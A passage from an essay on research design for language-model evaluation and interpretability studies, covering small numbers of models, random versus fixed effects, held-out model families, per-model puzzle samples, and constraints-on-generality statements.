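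The prediction interval is also unreliable with few units. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated meta-analyses with 3 to 100 studies. With seven studies that differed substantially, most methods produced intervals that contained 80% to 90% of true effects on average, instead of the intended 95%. A bootstrap method came close to 95% on average, but mostly because many of its intervals were too wide. With five studies, about 60% of its intervals contained more than 99% of the true effects, while a few contained only 20% to 60%. A prediction interval from five models is therefore only a rough warning about how much models may differ, and its exact limits are unreliable.

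### If only two to five models are available

Ecologists have the same shortage when they can study only a few mountains. In *Fixed or random?*, Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022) simulated how temperature affects plant height across two to eight mountains. When the analysis ignored differences in this effect between mountains, the false-positive rate was about 20% if the differences were small and about 80% if they were larger. They recommend planning for at least eight mountains. For studies with fewer, they suggest starting with a mixed model and switching to fixed effects if the software reports a singular fit.

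In *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, Gomes (2022) is less worried about a small number of levels, finding that it hardly affects the estimate of an average effect or its uncertainty. Oberpriller and colleagues found much the same when temperature had an equal effect on every mountain. These findings don't extend to an effect that differs from model to model. Eight models is also a modest target. With eight models and 200 puzzles, estimates of the model-slope standard deviation would still range from 0 to about 10 points when the true value is 6.

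A team that can't reach eight models still has four reasonable options.

A study of five models can report each one separately, so that readers can see whether the models agree. For one model, the drop on padded puzzles has a standard error of 4.2 points with 200 puzzles and 1.9 points with 1,000, so here the money is better spent on more puzzles. But agreement among five models is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if all five do worse on the padded puzzles, a two-sided sign test still gives a p-value of .06.

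A study can treat its models as fixed and report an average that applies only to them. Its title and abstract then have to name the models, because readers will otherwise assume a broader claim.

A team with few models can use an earlier, larger study's estimate of how much models differ. Suppose the team has three models and 200 puzzles. Using only its own data, it gets a 95% interval for models in general of about 16 points either way. If an earlier study of similar models and a similar effect estimated the model-slope standard deviation at 6 points, using that figure narrows the interval to about 9 points either way. The interval should be a little wider than that, because the earlier figure is itself an estimate.

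Figures borrowed from earlier studies need care, because a factor with a small share of the variance can still reduce the effective sample size the most. *AMEL* calculates that its 8,387 scores are worth about 870 independent ones, based on the items' 6.6% share of the variance. The models' share is only 2.6%, but each model has about 700 scores and each item about 133, so correlation within models makes more of the scores redundant. Applying the same formula to both factors gives about 300 independent scores. The figure of 870 is adequate for *AMEL*'s own claim, which doesn't extend to other model families, but a team planning a study of models in general should start from 300.

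Finally, the team can hold out a model family. The team develops its prompts and analysis on the other families, writes down what it expects from the held-out family, and then tests that family once. This guards against keeping prompts because they happened to work on the development models. The team has to hold out the whole family, not just its largest model.

Success in one held-out family is still limited evidence, as is a circuit found in a single seed. If the effect appears in all three of three held-out families, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 37% of families have it, provided that the families are a fair sample and the test doesn't give false positives. A failure can be more informative because it gives the team a specific difference to explain.

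### Giving each model its own puzzles

So far, every model has answered the same puzzles. A team that wants to estimate an average effect and can easily generate puzzles should instead use Clark's design and give each model its own sample. Judd and colleagues point out that, for the same number of responses per person, showing everyone different stimuli always gives more statistical power than showing everyone the same ones. If 30 people give 15 responses each, the shared design uses 15 stimuli and the separate one uses 450. When 450 is too many, researchers can split the people into three groups of ten and give each group its own 15 stimuli, for a total of 45.

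With 1,000 pairs, the puzzle team's options are:

| Design | Different puzzles | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 models, all with the same 100 puzzles | 100 | 3.3 |
| Two groups of 5 models, 100 puzzles per group | 200 | 3.0 |
| 10 models, each with its own 100 puzzles | 1,000 | 2.7 |
| 50 models, each with its own 20 puzzles | 1,000 | 2.1 |

The rule for dividing the budget doesn't apply when each model has its own puzzles. The number of different puzzles is then 1,000 however many models are used, so more models are always better if adding them requires no extra resources. The analysis is also simpler, because an ordinary t-test on the models' average drops is enough.

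Every model should still get both versions of each of its puzzles. The team should assign the puzzles at random, or one model may get an unusually distracting set. If all the puzzles come from the same 40 templates, every model still shares the error from that choice of templates, and only adding more templates will reduce it.

Leaderboards should give every model the same items, since a model may otherwise score higher only because its items were easier. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) scored 79 models on 80 shared items and found that items accounted for 74.5% of the variance in scores. Using the same items for every model reduced the smallest detectable gap between two models by 41%.

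### Writing down the limits

Even a well-designed study can mislead readers if they have to guess how far its findings apply. In *Constraints on Generality (COG)* (2017), Simons, Shoda and Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper in psychology include a short statement that names the populations the findings apply to and justifies that choice. The statement should cover the participants, materials and procedures, and any dependence on the time or place of the study. It should list known limits and others that experts would consider likely, but it doesn't have to anticipate every possible limit.

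This differs from a list of limitations because it also commits the researchers to a claim that others can test. If they say a finding applies to all adults, a replication with any sample of adults is a fair test of it. Similarly, researchers who claim an effect for "transformer language models" can't dismiss a failed replication just because it used a different model family.

For an interpretability paper, the model instances take the place of participants and the prompts take the place of materials. For an imaginary study of how models choose the right verb form, the statement could read:

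> We studied nine 160-million-parameter models that differ only in random seed, using 1,000 English prompts from 20 templates. Eight of the nine models used the two-step mechanism we describe (95% interval for the share of seeds: 52% to nearly 100%). We expect to find it in most other seeds of this training recipe, and on new templates in which one noun separates the subject from the verb. The attention heads involved differed between seeds, so we make no claim about their positions. We have no evidence about larger models, other families, instruction-tuned versions or other languages. A direct replication would train models from new seeds with the same recipe, write new templates of the same kind, and apply our test for each step without changing its threshold.

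The statement gives the share of seeds with the mechanism, because "we found it in several models" could describe eight out of nine or eight out of 80. It also makes clear that the researchers expect to find the mechanism again, but not necessarily in the same heads, so a team that finds it in different heads will know it has confirmed the claim.
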